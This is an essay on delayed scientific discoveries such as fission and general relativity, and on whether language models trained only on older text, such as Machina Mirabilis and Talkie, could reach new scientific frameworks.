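In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and produced more kinds of radioactivity than anyone could easily explain. They had split uranium nuclei, but Fermi concluded that he had made elements heavier than uranium. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann established that one of the products was barium, which has 56 protons to uranium's 92. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained the result within weeks.

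Pearson (2015), in *On the belated discovery of fission*, traces the delay mainly to a belief that neutrons could knock only small fragments out of a nucleus. This belief had good theoretical support. Gamow's theory of radioactive decay implied that a uranium nucleus hit by a slow neutron was 10^(−453) times as likely to split into equal halves as to emit a small fragment called an alpha particle. But this calculation assumed that the neutron interacts with only one cluster of particles in the nucleus. In 1936 Niels Bohr proposed that the neutron instead shares its energy with the whole nucleus.

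By then physicists also had a model of the nucleus as a drop of liquid and a formula for its energy. The formula implied that a uranium nucleus of 236 particles would release about 200 million electronvolts (roughly 0.85 million per particle) if it split in two, far more than any known nuclear reaction. Apparently nobody had done this sum for uranium. Meitner and Frisch needed to add only the idea that the drop could vibrate. Surface tension holds it together, while the electrical repulsion between protons pushes it apart. They estimated that the two balance at around 100 protons, so uranium, with 92, needs only a small push to split. Bohr exclaimed, "Oh, what idiots we have all been!" when Frisch told him.

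The chemist Ida Noddack had also suggested the bare idea at once, pointing out in 1934 that Fermi had not ruled out the nucleus breaking into several large pieces. Fermi knew of her paper and did nothing about it. Strassmann found signs of barium in 1936, but Meitner told him to throw the results away. Fermi even did an experiment that could have detected the fragments, but the aluminium foil he had wrapped around the uranium to block unwanted alpha particles also stopped the fragments. Other groups apparently saw the fragments' electrical pulses and blamed their equipment.

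Sime (2015), in *Lise Meitner and the discovery of fission*, points out that chemists mistakenly expected elements beyond uranium to behave like transition metals, which made it easier to take fission fragments for new elements. Pearson's published reply (2015), which has the same title, doubts that a correct periodic table would have made Fermi take Noddack more seriously.

### What each case lacked

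In this table, a dash means that people already had what they needed.

| Case | Data | Instrument | Mathematics | Concept | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranus, 1690–1781 | Nobody compared nights | Few telescopes showed a disc | – | – | – |
| Oxygen, 1774–77 | – | – | – | Gas that burning things absorb | Priestley and others resisted |
| Childbed fever, 1847–1880s | First results weak | No way to isolate microbes | No test for chance variation | Germs proposed in 1840, unproven | Most obstetricians resisted |
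| Background radiation, 1941–65 | One wavelength only | Sensitive receivers came later | – | Missing until 1948 | Few pursued the prediction |
| Fission, 1934–39 | Foil hid the fragments | – | Nobody did the energy sum | A drop that vibrates | Physicists ignored Noddack |

Oxygen is the clearest case of a missing concept, but Lavoisier could define even that in existing terms. People could have expressed the ideas needed for all five discoveries in the language of their time. The cases therefore give little support to the third step of the data-limit argument, that a learner cannot express a framework that its data do not contain. They fit the fourth step much better, because the accepted view repeatedly led experts away from an answer they could have reached. However, none of these discoveries replaced as much of a science as general relativity did, so the third step might still hold for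 the largest frameworks.

In *Postmature scientific discovery?*, Zuckerman and Lederberg (1986) call a discovery "postmature" if the methods for it existed earlier and scientists at that time could have understood it and appreciated its implications. Nuclear fission met these conditions by 1936. Their own example is the exchange of genes between bacteria, which Joshua Lederberg and Edward Tatum observed in 1946, although a suitable method had existed by 1908. Bacteriologists classified bacteria as *Schizomycetes*, or "fission fungi", and assumed that they reproduced only by dividing, so anyone who learned the subject from its literature learned that assumption along with the name.

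### Kuhn on anomalies

Kuhn thought that a discovery begins with an anomaly, something that violates what scientists expect from the accepted theory. They explore it and adjust the theory until the anomaly becomes what they expect. He argued that nobody can give an exact date for the discovery of oxygen, because discovering it meant finding out both that it exists and what it is, which took several years and more than one person.

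Kuhn's account suggests that the bias criticized in the fourth step also has a benefit. A person has to know the accepted theory well to notice that something is wrong, and a model that predicts the accepted view accurately may likewise be good at detecting departures from it. But those departures still have to be explained. By 1937 Hahn's group in Berlin had identified at least nine kinds of decay in bombarded uranium, and it explained them by assuming that some nuclei had several long-lived excited states. Astronomers used much the same strategy when they explained the odd motion of Uranus by assuming another planet, and they were right. Kuhn gives no rule for telling in advance whether an anomaly calls for an added assumption or a new theory.

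Many of Kuhn's first readers objected to this lack of rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, they thought rationality meant following rules, so he seemed to them to be calling science irrational. He replied that scientists learn good judgement mainly from worked examples. If he was right, it would be hard to write a program that decides when to abandon a theory, but a system that learns from examples might acquire some of that judgement.

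### Stent on premature discoveries

In *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (1972), the molecular biologist Gunther Stent calls a discovery premature if its implications "cannot be connected by a series of simple logical steps" to generally accepted knowledge. In 1944 Oswald Avery and two colleagues showed that DNA could transfer a hereditary trait from one strain of bacteria to another. Many biochemists then believed that DNA repeated the same four units in a fixed order, which would leave it unable to carry information. Stent argues that geneticists could therefore do little with Avery's result, though they knew of it, until Erwin Chargaff showed that the proportions of the units differ between species.

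One objection is that some scientists did use Avery's result. Zuckerman and Lederberg report that Lederberg read Avery's paper promptly and that it sharpened his interest in how bacteria reproduce. Within about a year he had planned the experiments that led to the 1946 discovery. Chargaff later said that Avery's paper had made him turn to DNA. A result can therefore be premature for most of a field and still give a few people in it a good starting point.

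Stent's criterion is also hard to apply without hindsight, because different people would count the steps differently. Meitner and Frisch went from barium to a model of the nucleus as a vibrating drop over a Christmas holiday, but nobody had taken those steps in the nearly three years since Bohr's paper.

According to Hook in *Prematurity in Scientific Discovery*, a collection of responses to Stent, Stent thought it appropriate for scientists to ignore premature claims so that false leads would not overwhelm science. His example was a series of reports that animals could acquire memories from extracts of other animals' tissue. Few neurophysiologists tried to check these reports, and they missed little, because the effect did not hold up. A bias towards accepted views also helps a model avoid false leads. Without one, it would propose many more correct ideas like Noddack's, but far more false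 ones like memory transfer.

### Stanford on unconceived alternatives

In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher P. Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly chosen the best theory they could think of when nobody had yet thought of a better one that the evidence of the time supported equally well. Charles Darwin, for example, thought that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. Stanford argues that Darwin never seriously considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both developed from the same inherited material. He infers that many present theories probably have equally good alternatives that nobody has thought of.

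This argument supports the second step of the data-limit argument, but it applies to people as much as to machines. Critics reply that a few nineteenth-century scientists are a poor guide to modern science. Ludwig Fahrbach points out that most scientific work dates from recent decades, so many more people have now looked for alternatives to the main theories. Stanford answers that funding and peer review have also made science more cautious about unorthodox ideas.

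Two of the five cases suggest a further objection. Henle had thought of germs and Noddack had thought of a nucleus breaking apart, but the experts set both ideas aside. In such cases, producing more hypotheses would not have helped much unless somebody also got better at choosing which ones to test.

### Simultaneous discoveries

The best historical evidence against a strong limit comes from discoveries that several people made independently at about the same time. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 of them, including the calculus and natural selection. They concluded that inventions become inevitable once the preconditions exist, although nobody can predict what the inventions will be. Robert Merton agreed in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge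 and tools accumulate and enough investigators turn to the problem.

Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each thought of natural selection, which makes it harder to attribute the idea to a rare kind of mind. Both credited Thomas Malthus's essay on population. They combined his argument that populations outgrow their food supply with what they knew about variation in animals and plants. Natural selection is therefore a good example of a major concept built from ideas and observations that were already available.

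According to Kelly (2010), the psychologist Dean Simonton found that the inventors on such lists look almost interchangeable. In 1963 the historian Derek de Solla Price gave a simple model of how simultaneous discoveries could happen. In it, 1,000 blindfolded people each reach at random for one of 1,000 apples. On average, 368 apples are grabbed by exactly one person, 184 by two, and about 80 by three or more. The remaining 368 stay on the tree. The model therefore also implies that people miss many of the discoveries within their reach.

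Stent doubted that simultaneous discoveries are as alike as the lists suggest. He thought that without James Watson and Francis Crick, other biologists would have found the structure of DNA in pieces over months or years, with mistakes along the way. This matters more for who deserves credit than for whether the structure was within reach. A more serious problem is that the discoverers often shared hints or instruments as well as published work. Lavoisier may have had a hint from Priestley about oxygen, and several astronomers saw sunspots within a few years of the first telescopes because they all had one. Merton's preconditions include tools as well as knowledge. Simultaneous discovery is therefore good evidence that a discovery was within reach of people with the equipment of their time, but weaker evidence that they could have made it from books alone.

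### The concepts that never arrived

Histories of delayed discovery can include only delays that ended. If an observation from 1950 still needs a concept that nobody has, it now looks like an unexplained discrepancy or a measurement error. Historians can calculate how long the delay lasted for oxygen or fission, but not the average delay or the share of observations for which no one ever finds the right concept. Lists of simultaneous discoveries have the same gap, because they cannot include a concept that no one has reached. Both kinds of history may therefore make concepts look easier to reach than they are.

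The choice of famous cases also has the opposite effect, making long delays seem more typical than they are. Historians write about a four-year delay over uranium but not about the many puzzling results that a colleague explained the same day.

Hindsight distorts individual cases too. It makes Noddack look far-sighted, but in 1934 physicists knew her partly for claiming, with her husband, a new element that others could not confirm. She also proposed no mechanism. To judge whether Fermi was wrong to ignore her, we would need a list of all the equally brief suggestions that came to nothing, and nobody kept one. Pearson concedes that most discoveries look in hindsight as if they could have come sooner.

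### A scientific community and a fixed corpus

Scientists also learn most of what they know from other people's writing, and they pick up its errors too. The physicists of 1937 resembled a language model because they had all learned from the literature that nuclei do not emit large fragments. But they could also do experiments. In all five cases, the answer became convincing only with new observations. Herschel saw a disc, Lavoisier weighed the products of his experiments, and Semmelweis changed practice on the ward. Penzias and Wilson had a receiver that could reliably measure a few kelvins, and Frisch detected the fragments with an ionisation chamber, an instrument Fermi's group had also used.

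How much a model trained on a fixed corpus would miss depends on the case. A model trained on the nuclear physics of 1936 could in principle have calculated that splitting a uranium nucleus would release about 200 million electronvolts and proposed Frisch's experiment, but it could not have run the experiment. The records of childbed fever up to April 1847 fitted several explanations, and Semmelweis tested his own by intervening.

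Communities also contain people who want different things. Zuckerman and Lederberg argue that risky problems tend to go either to established scientists, who can survive a failure, or to outsiders with little to lose. Lederberg was a medical student with no thesis to finish, so he could risk an experiment that would probably yield nothing. Copies of one model can produce different answers, but because they share the same training, they may also miss the same things. Giving them different instructions or data might help, but would not automatically give some of them a reason to persist with an idea that the others reject.

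Unlike the scientists in these stories, a model can train on the whole literature. Leo Szilard was looking for a nuclear chain reaction in 1934, and Pearson thinks he would have pursued Noddack's suggestion if he had heard of it. She had published it in a chemistry journal that few physicists read. A training corpus of everything in print by the end of 1937 would have contained her paper, the liquid-drop model and reports of the unexplained decays. It would also have contained many more papers that accepted Fermi's explanation.

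## General relativity and the argument that data could not have suggested it

General relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915, changed its field more than any of the discoveries in the last section did. Zahavy uses it as his test case because he thinks physicists had almost no data showing that they needed a new theory.

### The argument and its target

In Newton's theory, gravity is a force that acts instantly between any two masses. In 1907 its predictions matched nearly everything astronomers could measure, and Zahavy argues from this success:

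1. Newton's theory left almost no errors to correct. Its one known anomaly was in Mercury's orbit, and astronomers blamed that on an unseen planet, Vulcan.
2. A learner that improves by reducing its prediction errors would therefore have had no reason to replace the theory.
3. Deduction could not have supplied the new theory's premises either.
4. Einstein reached his central premise by abduction. He imagined what a falling observer would feel and inferred that gravity and acceleration are the same thing.
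5. Language models have no bodily experience to imagine with, so they cannot take this step.

Zahavy concedes that a language model that started from Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly derive the final equations, and that a model looking for inconsistencies in the literature might notice that Newton's absolute time conflicts with the theory of light. His argument therefore depends on where Einstein's assumptions came from.

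Zahavy is arguing against the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who described discovery as a kind of compression in "Driven by Compression Progress" (2008). Schmidhuber measures the length of a record that contains the theory and whatever it gets wrong, which is similar to how Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues scored formulas. On this view, a discovery shortens the record. If a better theory cuts it from 1,000 bits to 900, the learner has made 100 bits of progress. Zahavy replies that Einstein had nothing to compress, since the errors in Newton's theory were already close to zero.

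### Mercury, Vulcan and Neptune

Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit closest to the sun, moves around the sun by about 574 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). The pull of the other planets accounts for about 531 of these. Leverrier announced the unexplained remainder in 1859, and later astronomers put it at about 43 arcseconds.

Le Verrier proposed one or more small planets inside Mercury's orbit. The same reasoning about Uranus's orbit had led him to Neptune, which astronomers in Berlin found in 1846 within a degree of his predicted position. A learner that prefers adding a planet to changing the law of gravity would have been right about Uranus and wrong about Mercury.

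By 1907 few astronomers still believed in Vulcan, because photographs taken during solar eclipses had not shown it. Hugo von Seeliger had attributed Mercury's unexplained perihelion advance to dust near the sun. In 1894 Asaph Hall had tried changing the law of gravity so that the force weakens with distance as 1/r^(2+δ) instead of 1/r². Under this law, a planet's perihelion advances by about πδ radians per orbit. Mercury's unexplained advance is 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ radians per orbit, which gives δ = 0.00000016.

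Hall's correction is the sort of patch that Zahavy expects a compressing learner to choose. Suppose astronomers knew Mercury's extra advance to within 2 arcseconds, with errors that followed a bell curve. Recording the observation under a theory that misses by d arcseconds then takes about (d/2)²/(2 ln 2) extra bits. For Newton's theory, d = 43 and that is about 330 bits, whereas writing down δ takes perhaps twenty. But the same δ would shift the moon's orbit by about 140 arcseconds a century, and Ernest Brown's calculations of the moon's motion ruled that out in 1903.

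The first premise is therefore only partly right. A discrepancy of 43 arcseconds a century in Mercury's orbit would barely change the average error that a neural network minimizes over millions of planetary positions, but a learner that adds up the evidence would detect it easily. The discrepancy gave physicists strong evidence that something was wrong but almost no indication of the cause.

### From special relativity to curved spacetime

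A clearer sign came in 1905 from Einstein's special theory of relativity, in which no influence travels faster than light and observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events happen at the same time. In Newton's law, the force on a mass depends on where the other mass is at that moment, so the law gives no single answer when observers disagree about which events are simultaneous. Henri Poincaré saw the problem the same year and proposed that gravity travels at the speed of light.

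Zahavy acknowledges that a clash between theories started Einstein's search, but calls it a "weak signal" because nothing in the observations required a replacement for Newton's law. Two of the most successful theories in physics contradicted each other, which is a very strong signal even though it produced little prediction error.

In 1907, while reviewing how the rest of physics fitted with special relativity, Einstein had what he later called the happiest thought of his life. He realised that a person falling from a roof would notice no gravity nearby. Some algebra shows why. Let x be the distance a body has fallen. Its inertial mass mᵢ measures how hard it is to accelerate, its gravitational mass m_g measures how strongly gravity pulls it, and F is any other force on it. Newton's law gives

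mᵢ · x″ = m_g · g + F

where x″ is the body's acceleration. An observer falling alongside measures y = x − ½gt² instead, so y″ = x″ − g and

mᵢ · y″ = F + (m_g − mᵢ) · g

If the two masses are equal, the last term vanishes and the falling observer's equation of motion no longer contains gravity. Loránd Eötvös had found them equal to about one part in a billion. Einstein called this equality an "uncommonly peculiar experimental law", in a passage that Zahavy himself quotes. The thought experiment of the falling observer therefore began with data, although those data did not contradict Newton's theory.

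Newton had published a version of this result in 1687 and applied it to Jupiter's moons. Einstein's new step was to assume that it holds for light and clocks as well as for falling bodies. Under this assumption, called the equivalence principle, no experiment can distinguish a uniform gravitational field from acceleration. No measurement available in 1907 supported the extension to light. But the step had a precedent, because two years earlier Einstein had extended to light the principle of mechanics that steady motion makes no difference to the laws.

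Some consequences follow from the principle without a full theory. In a laboratory accelerating upwards at g through empty space, light takes about h/c to rise through a height h. In that time the ceiling gains a speed of gh/c, so the light's frequency on arrival is lower by a fraction gh/c². If gravity is equivalent to acceleration, light climbing away from the earth must also lose frequency, and clocks lower down must run slower. In 1911 Einstein used similar reasoning to predict that the sun bends passing starlight by a little under an arcsecond, and he asked astronomers to check during an eclipse.

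In 1912 Einstein concluded that he needed the mathematics of curvature, and his friend Marcel Grossmann showed him where to find it. Bernhard Riemann had worked out the geometry of curved spaces in 1854, and Gregorio Ricci-Curbastro and Tullio Levi-Civita had since turned it into a method of calculation. W. K. Clifford had suggested in 1870 that matter might be only small-scale variation in the curvature of space. Hermann Minkowski had joined space and time into a four-dimensional spacetime in 1908. The third step of the data-limit argument requires a concept from outside those the learner already has. But all the parts of "curved spacetime" were in print by 1912, though nobody had combined them into a theory of gravity.

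### Rival theories and the part Mercury played

Special relativity showed that Newton's law of gravity needed replacing, but it did not determine the replacement. In 1913, the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström proposed a simpler theory than Einstein's, describing gravity with one number at each point of spacetime instead of ten. It was consistent with special relativity and predicted that all bodies fall at the same rate. Einstein took it seriously enough to study it in 1914.

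Einstein and Grossmann published their own first attempt in 1913. They had already considered equations very close to the right ones but rejected them because they wrongly thought those equations didn't reproduce Newton's law for weak gravity. This table compares the theories' predictions, with the costs worked out as before. The deflection is for starlight that just grazes the sun.

| Theory | Extra advance of Mercury's perihelion, arcseconds a century | Cost of the miss | Deflection of starlight, arcseconds |
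|---|---|---|---|
| Nordström, 1913 | −7 | 450 bits | 0 |
| Einstein and Grossmann, 1913 | 18 | 110 bits | 0.87 |
| General relativity, 1915 | 43 | 0 bits | 1.75 |
| Measured | 43 | | 1.6 and 2.0 (two expeditions, 1919) |

Mercury mattered to Einstein throughout. He told a friend in December 1907 that he hoped a relativistic theory of gravity would explain its orbit. In 1913 he and Michele Besso calculated the figure of 18 arcseconds, and the failure was one of his reasons for giving up that theory in 1915. On 18 November 1915 he announced that his revised equations gave the right answer. For an orbit of average radius a and eccentricity e around a star of mass M, they predict an advance per orbit of

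6πGM / (c² · a · (1 − e²))

For Mercury this is 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ radians per orbit, or 43 arcseconds over the 415 orbits in a century. The calculation has no adjustable parameters. Einstein put the field equations in their final form a week later.

Mercury's orbit therefore did little to suggest general relativity but helped a great deal in choosing it. The orbit alone was not decisive, because a determined supporter of Nordström's theory could have added Seeliger's dust to explain it. The eclipse measurements of 1919 were much harder for Nordström's theory to accommodate. Even now the data do not single out one theory, because the rival that Carl Brans and Robert Dicke published in 1961 has an adjustable number that can bring its predictions as close to Einstein's as anyone likes.

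David Hilbert's work shows that the last stage did not depend on Einstein alone. Hilbert, a mathematician at Göttingen, heard Einstein lecture in the summer of 1915, looked for the equations himself, and submitted a paper five days before Einstein submitted his final version. Historians still dispute how complete Hilbert's first draft was. Hilbert started from Einstein's assumptions, so his work supports the view, which Zahavy accepts, that a capable reasoner could do the derivation. It provides little evidence about who else would have thought of the assumptions.

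### Whether compression would register the clash

A learner that compresses all of physics, not just planetary positions, might notice that Newton's gravity and special relativity disagree. Zahavy considers a version of this objection, which holds that Einstein compressed the laws rather than the data when he unified inertia and gravity. He answers that general relativity looks simple only in retrospect. The search for it led through abandoned equations and a more complicated geometry, and a compressing learner would have patched Newton's law before getting that far.

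This is a good objection to a learner that takes only small steps and keeps only immediate improvements, but it is weaker against one that can pursue several unfinished theories at once and compare their total lengths later. The objection concerns how a learner searches for theories, so it does not show that compression is the wrong goal.

Zahavy does not raise another difficulty, which is that a learner could keep both theories and add a rule to use Newton for planets and special relativity for fast electrons. It would then correctly predict nearly every measurement made before 1915. Tolerating the contradiction would lengthen the learner's description of the data only by that rule and a second set of rules for space and time. Removing the duplication might shorten the description by less than a new theory of gravity would lengthen it.

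The clash becomes a problem only if the learner also has to answer questions that nobody has tested, such as how quickly the earth would respond if the sun suddenly moved. The two theories give different answers, and a note about past measurements can't settle which to use. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) proposes building such a learner. The learner would adopt provisional axioms, derive their consequences with algebra software, and treat any contradiction as an error to reduce, much as training treats a wrong prediction. If this works, the second premise, that a learner had no error to learn from, would no longer hold. But the method would not pick out Einstein's theory, because Nordström's also removes the contradiction and is shorter.

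### Whether the step needs a body

The algebra for the falling observer involves no sensation. Einstein may well have needed to imagine falling to think of taking that point of view, but physicists change coordinates all the time. *Abduction Without a Body?* builds a general account on such changes. On this account, rewriting a problem can expose a hidden structure, and a reasoner can then propose that two apparently different things are one, which the paper calls identity abduction. Balani and Panda suggest that the equivalence principle is an example, since it treats inertial and gravitational mass as the same quantity.

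*Abduction Without a Body?* gives the example of a model that saw a diagram from gravitational-wave theory, proposed that its central mathematical structure was equivalent to one astronomers use to map dark matter, and then checked the equivalence. The paper presents this single episode only as evidence that such a step is possible.

Balani and Panda also report a reply by Yong Zheng-Xin, who points out that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations by a different and largely deductive route. Feynman started from special relativity and quantum field theory and assumed that a massless particle carries gravity. A particle with spin 0 leads to something like Nordström's theory, which does not bend light, while a particle with spin 2 leads to general relativity. The theory can therefore be derived without imagining a falling observer. But Feynman already knew the theory he was trying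 to derive, and quantum field theory did not exist in 1907.

Balani and Panda propose that a discoverer needs not a body but a physical penalty that grows with its error. They prove that a model with fixed parameters lacks such a penalty in one respect, because its uncertainty about the next word depends only on its parameters, its settings and the text so far, not on whether the answer is true. They also cite tests by Ahmed Gamal Eldin in which a language model's accuracy fell from 100% on familiar physics to 17% on unfamiliar cases, while its uncertainty hardly changed.

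The proof is correct but does not show enough to support the argument. A person's brain has no direct access to the truth either, and it reacts to an error only after detecting it. A model that checks its work, finds a contradiction and keeps calculating also does more computation because of the error. The historical case is weak too. The claim is that Planck could not accept classical physics' prediction of infinite energy, but Paul Ehrenfest named this "ultraviolet catastrophe" only in 1911, and historians generally doubt that it prompted Planck's work in 1900.

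Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, tested part of the dispute by giving language models incomplete tables and asking them to fill in a hidden part. In the simplest problem, one input leads to one output through an unknown set of states, and the obvious answer is a single state. The team then required that there be at most three states and an operation that moves some of them, undoes itself when repeated, and leaves the links to the input and output unchanged. The only solution has three states. The operation leaves the state that the input leads to in place and swaps the other two, which appear nowhere in the data.

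On the main set of problems, three commercial models gave the obvious answer in 106 of 108 trials without the constraints and the correct new answer in 159 of 162 trials with them. Across fourteen models, only one of 13,300 constrained answers was the obvious one, so these models could clearly depart from their default answer. But Shi and colleagues supplied the constraints and the form of the answer, and they leave open whether a model could propose those itself. The experiment is therefore closer to Einstein's work from 1912 to 1915, when he knew roughly what his equations had to satisfy, than to his idea of 1907.

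Mathematics may need a different account. Zahavy limits his proposal to the physical sciences, and *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) argues that none of induction, deduction or abduction can explain on its own where new mathematics comes from.

### Moving within a map and drawing a new one

Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, reaches Zahavy's conclusion without appealing to embodiment. In *Language models*, Misra (2025) asks readers to imagine a model trained on all physics before 1915, with unlimited computing power. He argues that it would never derive relativity, because it "cannot reject absolute time and propose spacetime". In his view, training gives a model something like a map of existing ideas, and the model can find new routes on it but cannot draw a new map. According to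 a summary of a podcast interview, *Columbia CS Professor* (2025), he thinks creating new maps will take an advance in the design of these systems.

Misra's example does not work as stated, because physics before 1915 already included Einstein's 1905 rejection of absolute time and Minkowski's 1908 spacetime, and both would have been in the model's training data. The claim needs either an earlier date or a different missing concept. The mathematics of curvature was also available by 1912.

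His experiments concern a narrower ability. In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) trained small networks built like language models to work out what kind of rule had produced some pairs of numbers from 0 to 15. With equal probability, the rule either added a fixed amount, wrapping round after 15, or matched inputs with outputs at random. For example, a network might see 3 → 7, 5 → 9 and 10 → 14. If the rule adds a fixed amount, the first pair makes the other two certain. If the matching is random, they have probabilities of 1/15 and 1/14, so the odds in favour of addition are 210 to 1.

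A network with 2.8 million parameters came close to these ideal odds, and one with 25 million came closer still. But when the structured rules had the form ax + b modulo 17, both networks failed completely, even though half of their training examples followed such rules. Dalal and colleagues did not try the longer and more gradual training that had helped with addition, so the failure may be due to the training method rather than to this kind of network.

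In every test, the network chose between kinds of rule that had appeared in its training. The results show that such networks can sometimes select a hypothesis almost perfectly, but they do not test Misra's claim that a network cannot invent one.

### Prediction and theory-building in physics

Shalyt and colleagues think AI research in physics has been moving away from the kind of work Einstein did. Early programs such as BACON searched data for explicit equations. The best-known recent successes, such as AlphaFold for proteins and GraphCast for weather, predict very accurately without producing a law. Physics developed in the opposite direction, from tables that predicted eclipses, through Kepler's laws, to theories built on general principles.

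They sort discoveries into new solutions, new equations and new mathematical frameworks, and as of July 2026 they found no AI discovery of the last kind. They attribute the trend to what researchers choose to build rather than to a fixed limit. The trend also depends on the choice of examples, since their own list of new equations includes formulas for particle scattering that language models recently produced. Human physicists produce a new framework only a few times a century, so a few years without one would be unremarkable even for them.

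Shalyt and colleagues think AI can already be creative. They cite an OpenAI model that disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane by combining techniques from two fields of mathematics. They think it is harder to judge which strange idea deserves years of work. Physicists rarely write down how they judge this, so a model has little to learn from, and its training also biases it towards the consensus. Einstein kept working on gravity for eight years while his best published theory was wrong.

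They also raise the possibility that physics is the bottleneck, because the remaining theories may be too complicated or too hard to test. To test this, they suggest giving AI systems artificial worlds with hidden laws, or running rediscovery tests. The AI researcher Demis Hassabis has proposed a rediscovery test for general relativity with a training data cutoff of 1911, four years after Einstein first published the equivalence principle.

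## Language models trained only on old text

Training a model only on the physics of Einstein's day is one way to test whether that physics was enough to reach general relativity. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis proposed a version of this at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He suggested training an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at the theory by itself. He presented this "Einstein Test" as an indicator of artificial general intelligence, which he defines as AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

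The cutoff year determines what the test measures. A cutoff of 1911 would leave the equivalence principle and four-dimensional spacetime in the training data, so a model that passed would only have done the later derivation, which Zahavy already accepts a model might do. A test of the leap itself would need training data that ends before 1907.

In May 2026 five researchers published a fuller protocol. The builders of a system first submit its design and training procedure. A committee of experts then chooses a historical breakthrough and assembles what people knew before it. The examiners tell the system which problems scientists of the time could not solve, without hinting at which facts later turned out to matter. The system may ask for experimental results, and a team of assistants supplies any that scientists could have obtained at the time. The run ends when the system gives up, claims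 to have finished or insists on a wrong answer. To pass, the system must produce a theory that is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

This protocol tests more than what a learner can get from fixed data, because the system can request experiments. Its rule about wrong answers is also so strict that Einstein would have failed with his 1913 theory, two years before he succeeded.

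### A model from before 1900

Michael Hla, an independent AI researcher, has made the most direct attempt so far. He trained Machina Mirabilis, a language model with about 3.3 billion parameters, on about 22 billion tokens (words and fragments of words) of text from before 1900. 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, recounts the results, drawing on a report in *Nature*. Hla hoped the model would produce quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. He gave it descriptions of observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal, and Einstein's thought experiment about a person in an accelerating lift.

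The model's best answer was that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which resembles Einstein's 1905 proposal that light delivers its energy in separate packets. But most of its answers failed because they imitated the style of old physics books without connecting the observations to one another.

Even the best answer contains only half of Einstein's idea. He also proposed that the energy of a packet depends on the light's frequency, so that

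greatest energy of an ejected electron = hν − W

where ν is the frequency, h is Planck's constant and W is the energy an electron needs to escape from the metal. Brightness does not appear in the formula. That is why brighter light frees more electrons but does not make them faster, and a bare statement that light comes in pulses does not explain this.

The model may not have invented the pulses either. In the 1890s George Stokes explained the newly discovered X-rays as a succession of independent pulses, and English physics books and journals discussed his theory. Einstein used Planck's work on radiation and Philipp Lenard's 1902 measurements, which no text from before 1900 could contain. A model with Hla's cutoff therefore depends on its examiner for such facts, and the examiner knows which ones to choose.

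The thought experiment about the lift is more revealing. Hla described to the model what Zahavy thinks a model without a body could not imagine, and the model still did not arrive at a theory of gravity, so something other than the lack of a body stopped it.

### How much the historical models can do

The likeliest obstacle is that the model was not very capable. Three other projects help to show how capable such models are:

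- TimeCapsule, which Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026), in *TIMECAPSULE*, trained on mostly British text from 1800 to 1875.
- TypewriterLM, which Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained on English text from 1700 to 1913, nearly all of it from books in Harvard's library.
- Talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained on books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases from before 1931.

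Luo and colleagues gave all four models the same tests. Two were sets of multiple-choice school science questions, one easier and one harder, on which guessing gets about 25% right. In another, the models had to give the year of a historical event from before their cutoff and a correct detail that was not in the question.

| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Training text, tokens | Easier science | Harder science | Earlier events recalled |
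|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsule | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 13 billion | 30% | 22% | 0% |
| Machina Mirabilis | 1899 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion | 37% | 24% | 5.6% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion | 43% | 28% | 6.2% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion | 56% | 36% | 34.5% |

Machina Mirabilis did no better than guessing on the harder school questions. Its failure to invent quantum mechanics is therefore almost no evidence about whether the physics of 1899 contained the necessary ideas. Even Talkie did worse than Qwen3-4B, a modern model less than a third of Talkie's size. Qwen3-4B scored 77% on the easier questions and 52% on the harder ones.

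Modern wording accounts for part of the weakness of models trained only on old text. When Luo and colleagues rewrote everyday multiple-choice questions in the prose of two centuries ago, the historical models Machina Mirabilis and TypewriterLM improved from 32% to 36% and from 36% to 40%, while Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66% to 54%. Testing a historical model in present-day English will therefore underestimate its ability, but only by a few points.

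Errors in the text are a bigger problem. Nobody published digitally in 1930, so software had to transcribe every page from a scan, and it makes many mistakes. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, a model trained on such software's raw output learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on copies typed by people. Simple automatic corrections raised this to about 70%. These figures are for ordinary text, and the results are probably worse for pages full of equations.

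The historical corpora also contain little of the relevant physics. The only dedicated collection of scientific papers in TypewriterLM's corpus, from the Royal Society, makes up 0.13% of it. Einstein, Planck and Minkowski wrote mainly in German, while these models were trained mainly or entirely on English. Extending TypewriterLM's corpus with more English books would therefore add little of the physics that Einstein was reading and writing in 1911.

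Talkie's builders tried to measure how much training on old text hurts performance. They trained a twin with the same design and the same amount of computing on modern web pages, and the twin did better on average. Removing questions about things that people in 1930 could not have known roughly halved the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that scanning errors and the subjects the old texts cover explain the rest. The two models had similar basic language and number skills.

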